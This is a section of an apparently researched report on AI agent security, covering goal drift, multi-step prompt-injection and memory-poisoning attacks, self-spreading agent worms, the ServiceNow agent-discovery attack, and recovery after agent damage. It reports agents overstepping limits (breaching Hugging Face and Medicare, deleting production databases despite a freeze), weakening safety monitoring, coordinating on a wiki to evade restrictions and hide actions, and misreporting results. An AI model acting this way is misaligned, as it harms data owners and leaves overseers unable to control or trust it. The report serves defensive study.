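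Losses also build up because each summary draws on the previous one. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 retained 53% of safety rules after one summary and 10% after five, even though the prompt told it to keep them. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this weakness by biasing the summary so that it omits a legitimate rule.

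An agent can follow a rule less often as a conversation goes on, even while the rule remains in its context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Qwen 3.5 followed one prohibition 60% of the time at the fifth turn of a conversation and 10% at the twenty-fifth. It followed the other four prohibitions at least 90% of the time throughout, and Gemma 4 never broke the one that Qwen often broke, so the effect depends heavily on the rule and the model.

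Long-term memory has a similar problem. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests of systems that merge an agent's older notes. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, a merged note kept a claim but dropped the source's limits on how the claim could be used. In accounts payable, for example, "an email says this supplier has changed banks, not confirmed" could become "this supplier has changed banks".

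Lost instructions have a clearer remedy than other kinds of drift. The rules can be kept where a summary can't change them. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract users' rules and attach them to each summary. This preserved more than 90% of the rules, compared with 17% in ordinary summaries. Few companies enforce such rules outside the model. In another study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, 84 to 96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control in the harness.

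### When a sub-goal replaces the goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, designed an experiment that several later studies build on. An agent manages a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The stocks that serve this goal differ from those that maximise profit. The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the same share in the test run. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

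In one test, the agent had to maximise profit temporarily, as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and then return to cutting emissions. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. GPT-4o mini drifted after just 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested new money correctly, even after 64 steps, though in the hardest runs it kept a few holdings it should have sold.

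The length of the context doesn't seem to explain this drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, the models mostly drifted much less. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. They suggest that agents copy the pattern of their own past actions, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

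Newer models resist pressure much better, but they can continue drift that another model started. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models over 30 steps in which messages from the fund's stakeholders argued for the competing goal. The models barely drifted, but several continued in the wrong direction when they took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. In the hardest version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but did not sell the wrong ones.

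Something similar could happen when an agent takes over a half-finished job from a cheaper model. If the cheaper model had been paying disputed invoices, the agent might keep paying them.

The result also makes asking an agent what its goal is a less reliable test for drift, because Menon's agents could name the right goal and still fail to pursue it. The question would have exposed many of the models that drifted most in the 2025 experiment, since they also named the wrong goal most often. The scores are a poor guide to how often a current agent would drift at work, because all of these models date from 2025 or earlier and few office tasks set two goals so clearly against each other.

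### Persisting past a limit

An agent that treats limits as problems to solve can do serious damage while still pursuing its assigned goal. OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during evaluation tasks. OpenAI afterwards began reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on its models' activity, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity". OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in remains the most severe case it has found.

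OpenAI has also begun to publish individual cases. In September it released six, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October the total was 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

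*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Journalists found at least one case before OpenAI disclosed it. Reuters reported that agents had hijacked a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later in October, ABC News reported that OpenAI agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring in two further cases.

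OpenAI's disclosures are good evidence that detection is hard. OpenAI built these models and has far more data on them than any customer, yet it took months to find two incidents it considered critical. The disclosures can't show how often other companies' agents overstep, and a notification doesn't prove that an organisation suffered harm.

### Slow steering by an attacker

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row under a standing rule, and put arguments against the rule in the code comments. In one setup, the rule was to save time by relying on an earlier login check, and the arguments were for checking again before each sensitive operation. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task, so a company that tested only the first task would have missed the problem.

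Most of this drift was towards more security and privacy, so someone who can edit the code could invent a security concern to override the company's instructions. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way, exporting user records without anonymising them after it read comments about how useful personal data was.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of slow attacks, with 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. An attacking model adjusted its text as the agent responded. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with no defence and with the better of the two defences tried against each type of attack.

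| Attack | How it works | GPT-5.1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | A malicious user wears down the agent's refusals over several messages | 59.8% → 20.7% | 27.2% → 6.9% |
| Tool chaining | A malicious user requests a series of harmless-looking tool calls | 94.6% → 48.6% | 73.3% → 46.7% |
| Objective drifting | Content the agent reads gradually changes its priorities | 73.7% → 7.8% | 5.3% → 0% |
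| Task injection | Planted text links the attacker's task to the user's through plausible steps | 21.5% → 2.8% | 0% → 0% |
| Memory poisoning | Planted text becomes a false memory that later justifies a harmful action | 51.3% → 27.0% | 38.8% → 8.1% |

Spreading an attack over several steps made it more effective against most models. For example, a single injected message worked against GPT-5.1 2% of the time, while a multi-step attack worked 21.5% of the time.

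Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences built for single messages don't transfer well to long attacks. That seems too pessimistic for objective drifting, where a detector that read tool results stopped most of the attacks on GPT-5.1. But the paper's main results don't cover false alarms, and some detectors of injected text block a lot of harmless work. The conclusion fits tool chaining much better because the individual calls look harmless, as in the invoice example, which leaves a filter little to detect.

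### How products try to catch drift

Most guardrails with published test results judge one passage or one tool call at a time, and research on attacks has a similar emphasis. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies, including 22 that attacked working agents, and found less evidence on threats that develop over long tasks. The review notes that its selection may not represent the whole field. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 papers and reports that none of the benchmarks tests threats that build up across sessions, although AgentLAB's memory-poisoning cases appear to.

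Some products analyze more than one step. The judge in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's earlier messages, some gateways keep a session history, and Proofpoint claims to check intent across a whole task. Published tests of whether commercial products can detect gradual drift are hard to find, so the evidence for each method is mostly indirect.

A learned baseline is a record of what an agent normally does, such as which tools it uses, how often, and on what data. The product raises an alarm when the agent departs from it. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to state the agent's goal. A baseline might well have flagged OpenClaw, which went from suggesting deletions to carrying out more than 200. It would probably do worse with 300 payments at the end of a month, when a surge is normal. New suppliers, new tasks and model updates could cause false alarms, and a baseline that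 keeps learning may come to treat slow drift as normal.

Other products use a second model to compare the agent's actions with its stated goal. Auto mode has some of the best public evidence, but it missed far more overstepping in one test than in another, and neither test measured gradual drift. A monitor for drift also needs to read the original request, stored separately, along with any changes the employee made later. If it reads the same summary as the agent, it won't have the rule about disputed invoices either.

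Even the original request may be too vague to check. In Menon's simulation, GPT-5-mini struggled to follow its goal until its instructions made clear that the budget included stocks it already held, so what looked like drift was partly the result of an unclear instruction. "Clear the overdue invoices" is similarly unclear because it doesn't say whether a disputed invoice counts as overdue. A strict monitor would interrupt legitimate payments, while a lenient one would let all 300 through. Saebo and colleagues had difficulty even with yes-or-no rules. Their language-model judge was inconsistent at recognising intentional drift, so they relied mainly on searching the code for particular phrases, which works only when breaking a rule leaves a recognisable trace.

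Limits on steps, spending or deletions avoid this difficulty, because software can count actions without understanding the task. A cap of ten deletions an hour, enforced outside the model, would have saved most of Yue's emails. False alarms are predictable because they happen when there is an unusual amount of legitimate work. But a limit on each payment would not stop the agent that splits 120,000 into two transfers, so the limit has to cover the total as well. Limiting steps is less practical, because an ordinary task can take hundreds of tool calls, while in AgentLAB, task injection against GPT-4o succeeded about 80% of the time within five attack turns.

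ToolFence combines limits with some knowledge of the task, because it tracks which stage of the work the agent has reached. It reduced but did not eliminate the many-step attacks from AgentLAB. Li and colleagues used versions of these attacks prepared in advance, so an attacker who adapted to ToolFence might succeed more often.

Approval prompts leave the decision to a person. Yue had asked for this, but the request was only a sentence in the agent's context. If the harness had required confirmation before every deletion, summarizing the context could not have removed the requirement. But people approve too readily. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, and the human testers compared with auto mode did so even for dangerous commands. One request to pay 300 invoices, with the disputed ones marked, would give the employee a better chance of noticing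 the mistake than 300 separate requests. Shah and Kathrotia also recommend recording how many times the agent has used each approval, so that permission for one batch doesn't cover the next.

Monitoring of this kind depends on records that many agents don't keep. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitor designed to check the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. In their own design, the harness records what goes into each summary and what comes out. In 240 test runs with deliberate faults, this design caught violations that weren't detected from logs of tool calls alone. In accounts payable, software could use such a record to find that the rule about disputed invoices had disappeared, and hold the next payment until someone restored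 the rule.

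## Can products stop one compromised agent from compromising others?

Products can block some of the steps by which one agent compromises another, but no product category covers all of them. Inter-agent compromise is the spread of malicious influence from one agent to another through messages, shared memory or delegated work. It often succeeds in experiments, but there are very few records of real harm.

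### How an attack reaches another agent

An attack can spread between agents in at least four ways:

- Messages: an agent takes another agent's message into its context, where text in the message can act as an instruction.
- Shared memory: one agent saves a false claim in a common store, and another retrieves it later.
- Delegated tasks: a misled agent hands part of its work to a more powerful agent, which carries it out.
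- Agent descriptions: some agents choose a helper by reading descriptions of what other agents do. A forged or misleading description can attract tasks and data meant for a different agent.

Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026) point out in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* that a malicious web page can affect agents that receive only a summary of it.

A company might use one agent to read accounts payable email and another to make payments. An email could falsely claim that a supplier has changed banks and that the finance manager has approved the change.

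| Where the claim arrives | What is there | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading agent | The full email and its sender's address | Evidence that the manager approved anything |
| Shared notes | "Supplier has a new account, approved by finance" | The fact that this came from an email |
| Paying agent | A request with the order number, amount and new account | The email and the manager's actual decision |
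| Bank | A valid request from an authorised agent | The reason for the payment |

The reading agent rewrites the claim as a routine request before it reaches the paying agent, which leaves little for a filter to detect. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*, a September 2026 review of 197 works on multi-agent systems, explains that the result can be unsafe even when every exchange is valid on its own, because a summary or handoff drops a claim's origin or purpose.

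### Why a signed message can still be false

Some identity products let an agent sign its messages. A signature shows that a message came from the reading agent and that nobody altered it on the way, so a criminal can't easily impersonate that agent. But in this fraud the reading agent did send the request, so a signature wouldn't stop it. A chain of tokens that names the employee and both agents wouldn't help either, because it records who passed on authority, not whether the account number is right.

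Guidance has a similar gap. According to *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), OWASP's guide covers deception by compromised or impersonated agents, but not false reports that agents in valid roles make while pursuing a goal. For example, an agent told to clear its queue might report an approval it never checked.

The paying agent also needs to know where each claim came from, and information-flow labels could record that. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* describes research systems that attempt this across several agents. Maris checks messages and tool calls against a policy, but only if they pass through its monitors. Agentic JWT ties a permission to what the user intended. According to the review, keeping such limits attached to a message after an agent rewords it is an open problem.

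### Teams of agents that ran malicious code

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT). In a typical team, a coordinating agent assigns work to others that browse the web, read files, and write or run code. The user made a harmless request, such as asking the agents to open a web page. The page contained text made to look like an error message, which the browsing agent reported as a real error. The coordinator then tried to fix the error by having another agent run the attacker's code.

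Averaged across models, this attack succeeded in 45 to 64% of runs, depending on the framework and the type of coordinator. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded in at most 1%. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but teams that used GPT-4o ran it in 58 to 90% of the web attacks.

Some agents flagged the danger but didn't prevent it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings beside the malicious code but reported success to the coordinator, which then told it to run the code. The coordinator relied on status reports, which the team needs to recover from real errors, so a company can't simply block them.

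These models date from 2024, and newer ones resist fixed attacks much better. Triedman and colleagues compared the attack with harmless tasks, direct requests and ordinary injections, but they didn't show the same false error to a single agent, so their results can't show how much of the weakness comes from using a team. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* considered a single-agent comparison relevant in 21 evaluations, but only six included one.

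### Attacks that copy themselves

*AgentWorm* (2026) tested whether an attack could spread by itself among OpenClaw agents on an isolated network. A single message led an agent to save the attack in its startup configuration, act on it after a restart and pass it to other agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the full sequence succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models. In tests that stopped after five hops between agents, attacks carried by web links or skills averaged more than four hops. Attacks carried only by conversation averaged three, because the wording degraded as agents repeated it.

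A tool filter stopped some agents from running the harmful command, but they still passed the attack on. A company that looked only at blocked commands could conclude that its guardrail had worked even though the attack was still spreading. In every persistence test, once the attack was in an agent's configuration, it survived all five restarts.

Isolation worked much better than warnings. A temporary sandbox that prevented agents from changing the host's configuration reduced the success rate of the full attack sequence to zero. The most specific warning in the agents' prompts reduced it only from 65% to 37%. This is good evidence for sandboxing against attacks that need to install themselves, but not against attacks such as false payment requests, which can succeed with a single message.

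Using agents built on different frameworks doesn't necessarily stop an attack from spreading between them. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), an attack infected three agents in a chain that crossed frameworks, as it did in chains within each of three frameworks. After the first message, the agents' scheduled activity spread the attack without human action.

OpenAI has found the same kind of behaviour in its own tests. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company's internal red-team system found injections that simulated agents copied into their emails and files. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and said it had observed no impact outside simulated tool calls. It plans to train future models against such copying. Outside commentators also recommend limiting which agents can write or send data, which would help even if the training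 fails.

### Network structure and majority votes

How agents are connected affects how far an attack can spread. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites work in which false information spread differently through networks with a few highly connected agents than through networks of tight clusters. It also cites an attack designed to copy itself across many network layouts, so changing how agents are connected may slow an attack without stopping it.

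A company can at least put its strongest checks on the most important connections between its agents. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* describes MESA, a system that ranks these connections by their importance to security. In accounts payable, the first connection to examine is the one from the agent that reads strangers' email to the agent that can make payments.

Giving several agents the same task may not help if some of them are malicious. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, studied systems in which a manager agent gives a subtask to a group of agents and combines their answers. They tested malicious answers on a copy of the system and refined them until the answers misled the manager. The attack's success rate reached 100% against some existing ways of combining answers.

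The SecMAS defence chooses the answer most similar to a large enough subset of the others. It withstood every attack tested, including versions adapted to it, but it assumes that most agents are honest. Honest agents can also agree on a wrong answer. Three agents that read the same forged invoice would probably all return the criminal's account number, and SecMAS would have no basis for rejecting it.

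### Agent discovery in ServiceNow

In November 2025, AppOmni, which secures online business software, demonstrated an attack that used agent discovery in ServiceNow's Now Assist, a commercial product. Now Assist agents can find and recruit one another to complete a task. Agents published to the same channel joined the same team and became discoverable by default.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, created a user who could submit support tickets but couldn't read other people's. This user submitted a ticket containing malicious instructions. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent recruited a second one that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them.

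ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout. Giving the agents different jobs didn't help, because both ran with the administrator's permissions. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data out.

ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". Patching the model would therefore not fix the problem. AppOmni recommends requiring human approval for powerful actions and putting agents with different levels of power in separate teams. Separate teams would have prevented the ticket agent from recruiting the agent that edited records.

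AppOmni (2025) also used the finding to promote its own product, AgentGuard, which it launched on 19 November. The company claims that AgentGuard prevents prompt injection and quarantines malicious users in ServiceNow. The product checks whether agents depart from their original task. That approach suits this case because an agent categorising one ticket does not need to copy another, but AppOmni's account of the attack includes no detection rates.

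Costello chose the agents and set up the test, so the case shows that the default settings allowed the attack, but it doesn't show that criminals used it. The MIT AI Agent Index also records it as risk research rather than an incident.

### Five questions to ask about a defence

*When Safe Agents Fail Together* proposes describing any defence by the attack path it targets, what it can observe, how it can intervene, what it has to trust, and what recovery is possible if it fails. The table describes three kinds of product in these terms, as companies typically use them.

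| | Gateway | Signed agent identities | Guardrail on each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path targeted | Harmful requests between agents and tools | Impersonation and altered messages | Malicious text entering or leaving one agent |
| Observation | Requests routed through it | The sender's identity and whether the message changed | That agent's text |
| Intervention | Block or hold a request before it runs | Reject unknown or revoked senders | Block text before the agent reads or sends it |
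| Trust | Complete routing and accurate rules | Safe keys and senders that nobody has misled | A detector that recognises the attack |
| Recovery | Logs can help trace related requests | Revoking a key stops new messages | Usually none |

The gateway has the best chance of catching the false bank account. If it compares the number with a supplier record that neither agent can change, it can stop the payment without tracing how the claim spread. It could miss the message between the agents, because a gateway may not check delegated work, depending on how the company routes it. The message would pass a check of signed identities, and a guardrail on the paying agent would treat the request as ordinary.

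Adding more products doesn't necessarily stop a compromise from spreading between agents. A company could put a guardrail on every agent and still have no check on the notes the agents share. Deng and colleagues argue that monitoring should follow the whole chain of delegation, including who delegated what. Guardian agents are the closest product category, but most are still prototypes or pilots.

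Buyers also have little evidence for comparing products. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* examined 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems. Twenty recorded full trajectories, but only one of those explicitly mapped how events depended on each other. In 42 evaluations, the set of agents stayed fixed, so they couldn't show what happens when an unfamiliar agent joins. Studies also define a successful attack differently. One may count each agent an attack reaches, while another counts only completed thefts, so their percentages aren't comparable.

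### How much of this security guidance covers

Existing guidance only partly helps companies. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats. A score of 1 meant minimal guidance, 2 meant moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 meant a direct and specific remedy. A framework counted as covering a threat if it scored at least 2.

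OWASP's agentic security guidance had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, but gave direct and specific remedies for only 14.5% of the threats. A US Defense Department toolkit for generative AI and a framework called ATFAA-SHIELD each covered 62.2%, and the lowest coverage was 6.2%. The 34 threats involving misplaced trust between agents averaged 1.369 across all 16 frameworks, the third-lowest average among nine categories.

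The study's abstract also states that no framework covers a majority of any category. This can't be right if coverage is defined the same way in both claims, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all the threats must cover more than half of at least one category.

These scores measure written guidance, not products. A product might stop a threat that the guidance omits, or follow the guidance and still fail. Nguyen and colleagues state that the threats they list are plausible but do not necessarily correspond to confirmed weaknesses or real attacks. They used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidates from technical descriptions, had a certified professional review them, and organised them into 193 items. One of the five items that no framework covered was "other" risks of trust between agents, which would be hard for any guidance to address.

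### An urgent gap or a laboratory threat?

The closest recorded case of spread outside a laboratory is the German wiki that OpenAI's agents hijacked, and it involved no outside attacker. According to 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article about the Reuters investigation, researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The agents used the wiki as a message board, where they exchanged ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they had done. When an administrator began deleting the pages, the agents made backups.

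This shows that agents can pass harmful advice to one another through an ordinary website, without a direct connection. The number of edits doesn't measure how many agents behaved worse because of what they read. Evidence of a criminal using one company's agent to compromise another is even harder to find.

The main reason to treat the threat as urgent is that an attacker needs so little. AgentWorm worked on an unmodified agent framework, and the ServiceNow attack relied on default settings and a low-level account. Research may also be missing slower attacks. Chu's survey rates slow-developing threats involving several agents, their wider ecosystem or their governance as the most severe, but they made up only 6.3% of the topics assigned to 116 papers. Chu was the only person assigning topics, and the small share may partly reflect how few such systems there were to study.

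However, the highest success rates come from test systems, often with older models or no active defenders, and criminals still have cheaper methods. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* cautions that a weakness shown in a benchmark may not be common in deployed systems. The evidence so far suggests that this is mostly a laboratory threat, although a company reviewing its records could easily mistake a false message between two agents for an ordinary error.

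How urgently a company needs this protection depends on what its agents can reach. If they work separately and can't change anything important, a specialised product is hard to justify. If an agent that reads strangers' email can instruct one that sends money, the company should already require the paying agent to take account numbers only from a protected supplier record. That rule would block a false account number whether the email-reading agent had been attacked or had made a mistake.

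## Can products contain and undo what an agent has done?

Companies can often restore files and databases that an agent has damaged, but they usually do it with ordinary backups. Hardly any AI security products deal with the aftermath of a failure, and no product can take back a leaked document.

Of the 239 products in the AI Defense Matrix Catalog, nine cover any kind of response and two cover recovery. Zeltser reports that he and Yu deliberately searched for such products and mostly found announcements, features promised for later, and general recovery tools with an AI label.

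Research has a similar gap. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed, 247 aim to prevent attacks, 141 to detect them and 48 to limit the damage. Only 14 are corrective: they repair what an attack changed, for example by cleaning an agent's memory. Two are for recovery, which in this review means support such as audit trails, revoking access and notifying people affected. These counts are approximate, because the two coders initially agreed on a safeguard's type only 69% of the time.

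The catalogue's count of recovery products understates what companies can already restore. The AI Defense Matrix covers AI assets, so its recovery column lists things like restoring an earlier version of a model or an agent's prompts. A customer database that an agent deletes isn't an AI asset, so an ordinary backup of it wouldn't count. The lack of recovery products may therefore be a less serious mismatch than it looks, even though data loss was the most common harm in ROGUE-AI's real-world incidents.

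*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how often damage is permanent, drawn from public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 31% of cases were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved some permanent loss. People who lose their work for good may be more likely to complain in public, so the share of cases with permanent loss could be lower in everyday use. The Agent Incident Registry can't settle the question because, according to Kumar and colleagues, too few sources state whether the harm was reversible.

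### What recovery requires

Suppose a malicious email has put a false bank account number in the accounts-payable agent's notes, and the agent has already paid two invoices to that account. The company now has to do five things.

1. Stop the agent and everything it started. Ending the conversation may leave a script running or a scheduled job waiting for midnight. The stop control also has to work from wherever the employee is, which it didn't when OpenClaw was deleting Yue's emails.
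2. Revoke its credentials and cancel work in progress. Revoking the first agent's access doesn't necessarily cancel a payment it has already passed to the second. Zeltser advises buyers to ask vendors what happens to these "in-flight delegations".
3. Reconstruct what happened. The company needs records from the harness, the order database and the bank, because agents are poor witnesses. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent had reacted, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and 11% gave a false account.
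4. Restore the data. Returning the whole supplier database to last week's version would remove the false account number, but also a week of legitimate changes.
5. Clean the agent's memory. The false number may also be in summaries, shared notes and the second agent's records. A backup of the notes helps only if it predates the email.

The order of the recovery steps matters. If the company restores the supplier record while the agent is still running, the agent may overwrite it again from its notes. Staff also lose evidence of how the fraud happened if they delete the notes before copying them.

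### Actions that software can't take back

A rollback can reverse changes only in systems the company controls.

| What the agent did | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or changed records | Restore a backup or snapshot | Loss of legitimate changes made since |
| Saved a false note | Delete the note and its copies | Decisions the agent based on it |
| Sent an email | Send a correction | The recipient's copy |
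| Completed a payment | Ask the bank or recipient to return it | The loss, if they can't or won't |
| Disclosed a password | Change the password | Anything the attacker did before the change |
| Disclosed customer data | Notify the customers | The attacker's copy |

Zhong and colleagues argue that an agent can make reversible changes freely if someone reviews them before they become final, but that software should check access to secrets beforehand, because a leak can't be undone. Treating the two differently would also reduce the number of approval requests.

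A delay can make some irreversible actions reversible. In accounts payable, the company could hold any payment to a new account for a day while someone phones the supplier on a known number.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software entrepreneurs. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote the code. Lemkin hadn't realised that the test and live versions of the app shared one database.

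Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and, according to SaaStr's own account, there were eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands and deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin announced the loss on X on 18 July.

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted running commands without permission (Fortune, 2025) and said that a rollback was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's 19 July post saying that Replit was wrong "and the rollback did work". Fortune calls this a manual recovery, probably because Lemkin started the rollback himself.

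Replit had launched the feature two months earlier. In *Replit App History*, Soto (2025) explains that each checkpoint covers the app's code, its database and the agent's memory. The database provider, Neon, keeps a history of changes, typically for up to seven days. To undo a mistake, Neon creates a version of the database as it stood at the checkpoint. Replit then makes this the current database and restores the matching code and agent memory.

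The Stack points out that Replit's public documentation described the rollback, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation about it. The evidence that the data was restored is Lemkin's own account, in which he doesn't say whether any recent entries were lost. A rollback discards every change after the checkpoint, including the user's. That matters little for an app still under construction, but a company processing invoices could lose a day's work.

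Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from live ones and confining the agent to development by default. It also improved the rollback system, gave the agent access to the recovery documentation, and started work on a planning mode in which the agent changes nothing. With Replit's *Data recovery*, users can now restore a live database to a chosen moment in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan.

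Separating the databases was probably the most valuable change. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident for ROGUE-AI, current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with a shared database, but in none of the 15 where the tests used a temporary one. Restoring the data did not correct the agent. On 20 July, Lemkin reported that it had broken another freeze within seconds.

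### When the agent can delete the backups

A similar deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was harder to reverse. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours.

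The founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in a post copied on Readwise that the agent had used an access token created for routine work on web domains. The same token could delete storage volumes. Railway, the cloud provider, kept the backups in the same volume as the data, and the newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old.

Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full. According to the news aggregator Particle News, the data came from Railway's off-site disaster backups, and Railway now holds such deletions for 48 hours so that customers can undo them. Keeping an off-site copy that the agent's token couldn't reach is an old precaution, and it made recovery possible after the more convenient backups had failed.

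### What recovery products do

The clearest example of a product for undoing an agent's actions is Agent Rewind, which the backup company Rubrik launched in August 2025. It links each action to the prompt and plan behind it, then uses Rubrik's backup system to reverse changes to files, databases, settings or code repositories (Virtualization Review, 2025). Zeltser's guide lists the company's Rubrik Agent Cloud under rollback.

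Rubrik says customers can roll back only what changed. If this works well, an accounts-payable team could reverse an agent's edits to supplier records and keep the edits employees made the same morning, which they could lose by restoring the whole database. Selective rollback is harder when changes depend on each other, for instance if an employee has approved an order using a record the agent altered. Independent tests are hard to find, and the listed rollback targets don't include bank transfers or sent emails.

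Identity suspension contains an agent by blocking its credentials, so that it can't start new work in the systems that accept them. This is well established for ordinary accounts, and Salesforce and Salesloft did much the same when they revoked Drift's stolen tokens. Suspension doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and how well it contains the agent depends on whether it also covers sub-agents, tokens already issued and queued jobs.

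Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Zeltser's example is Hirundo, which presents unlearning as a way to recover a model. Unlearning could help if someone had planted harmful training data, but the false bank account is in the agent's notes, so changing the model wouldn't remove it. There is also little public evidence on repairing a compromised agent's model. Truong-Le and colleagues cite a test of a related method, further training on clean data, and rate its protection against a planted backdoor as limited.

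The best test results come from YoloFS, a research filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent can't accept its own changes, but after each command YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state.

With YoloFS, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the agent mistook the changes for part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. The code is public and works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini. YoloFS covers files on the user's computer, so it would not have saved PocketOS's remote database.

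### Does recovery depend on people?

Zeltser says products are scarce because response and recovery depend more on people, and advises companies to handle both with their staff, written procedures and existing recovery tools.

The two database deletions partly support this. Lemkin got his data back because he tried the rollback against the agent's advice, and PocketOS needed help from its provider. People also have to decide whether restoring a database is worth losing a morning's orders, and whom to tell about a leak.

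But both recoveries depended on a copy that software had already saved. Stopping a process, revoking a token and restoring a snapshot are technical operations, and a deletion that takes nine seconds is over before anyone can stop it by hand. YoloFS even helped agents reverse some of their own mistakes. Zeltser's argument therefore explains who has to make the decisions, but it is less good at explaining why so few products help carry them out.

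Another reason is probably that guardrail vendors lack the necessary access. A vendor can read an invoice without being connected to the bank or the supplier database. To undo the agent's work, it would need permission to change each of those systems, and each would need a way to reverse the change. Backup companies and cloud providers already have some of that access, which may be why Rubrik was early to offer an undo feature.

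There is therefore a strong case that ordinary tools fill much of the gap for lost data. Version control, which stores successive versions of code, made some of the cases in Zhong's study easy to fix. But Git, the most common version-control system, tracks only selected files in a project, and 42% of the cases involved harm outside the project. Git also normally keeps its history in a folder that the agent can delete.

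Ordinary backups also depend on someone noticing the damage in time. A seven-day history is enough to recover a database if its owner notices the deletion immediately, but not to correct a false account number that has been in an agent's notes for a month. Even when a backup tool can restore an earlier state, it may not be able to tell the agent's changes from an employee's, especially if both used the same account. A specialised product could add most to recovery by tracing actions to a particular agent and finding every copy of a poisoned note.

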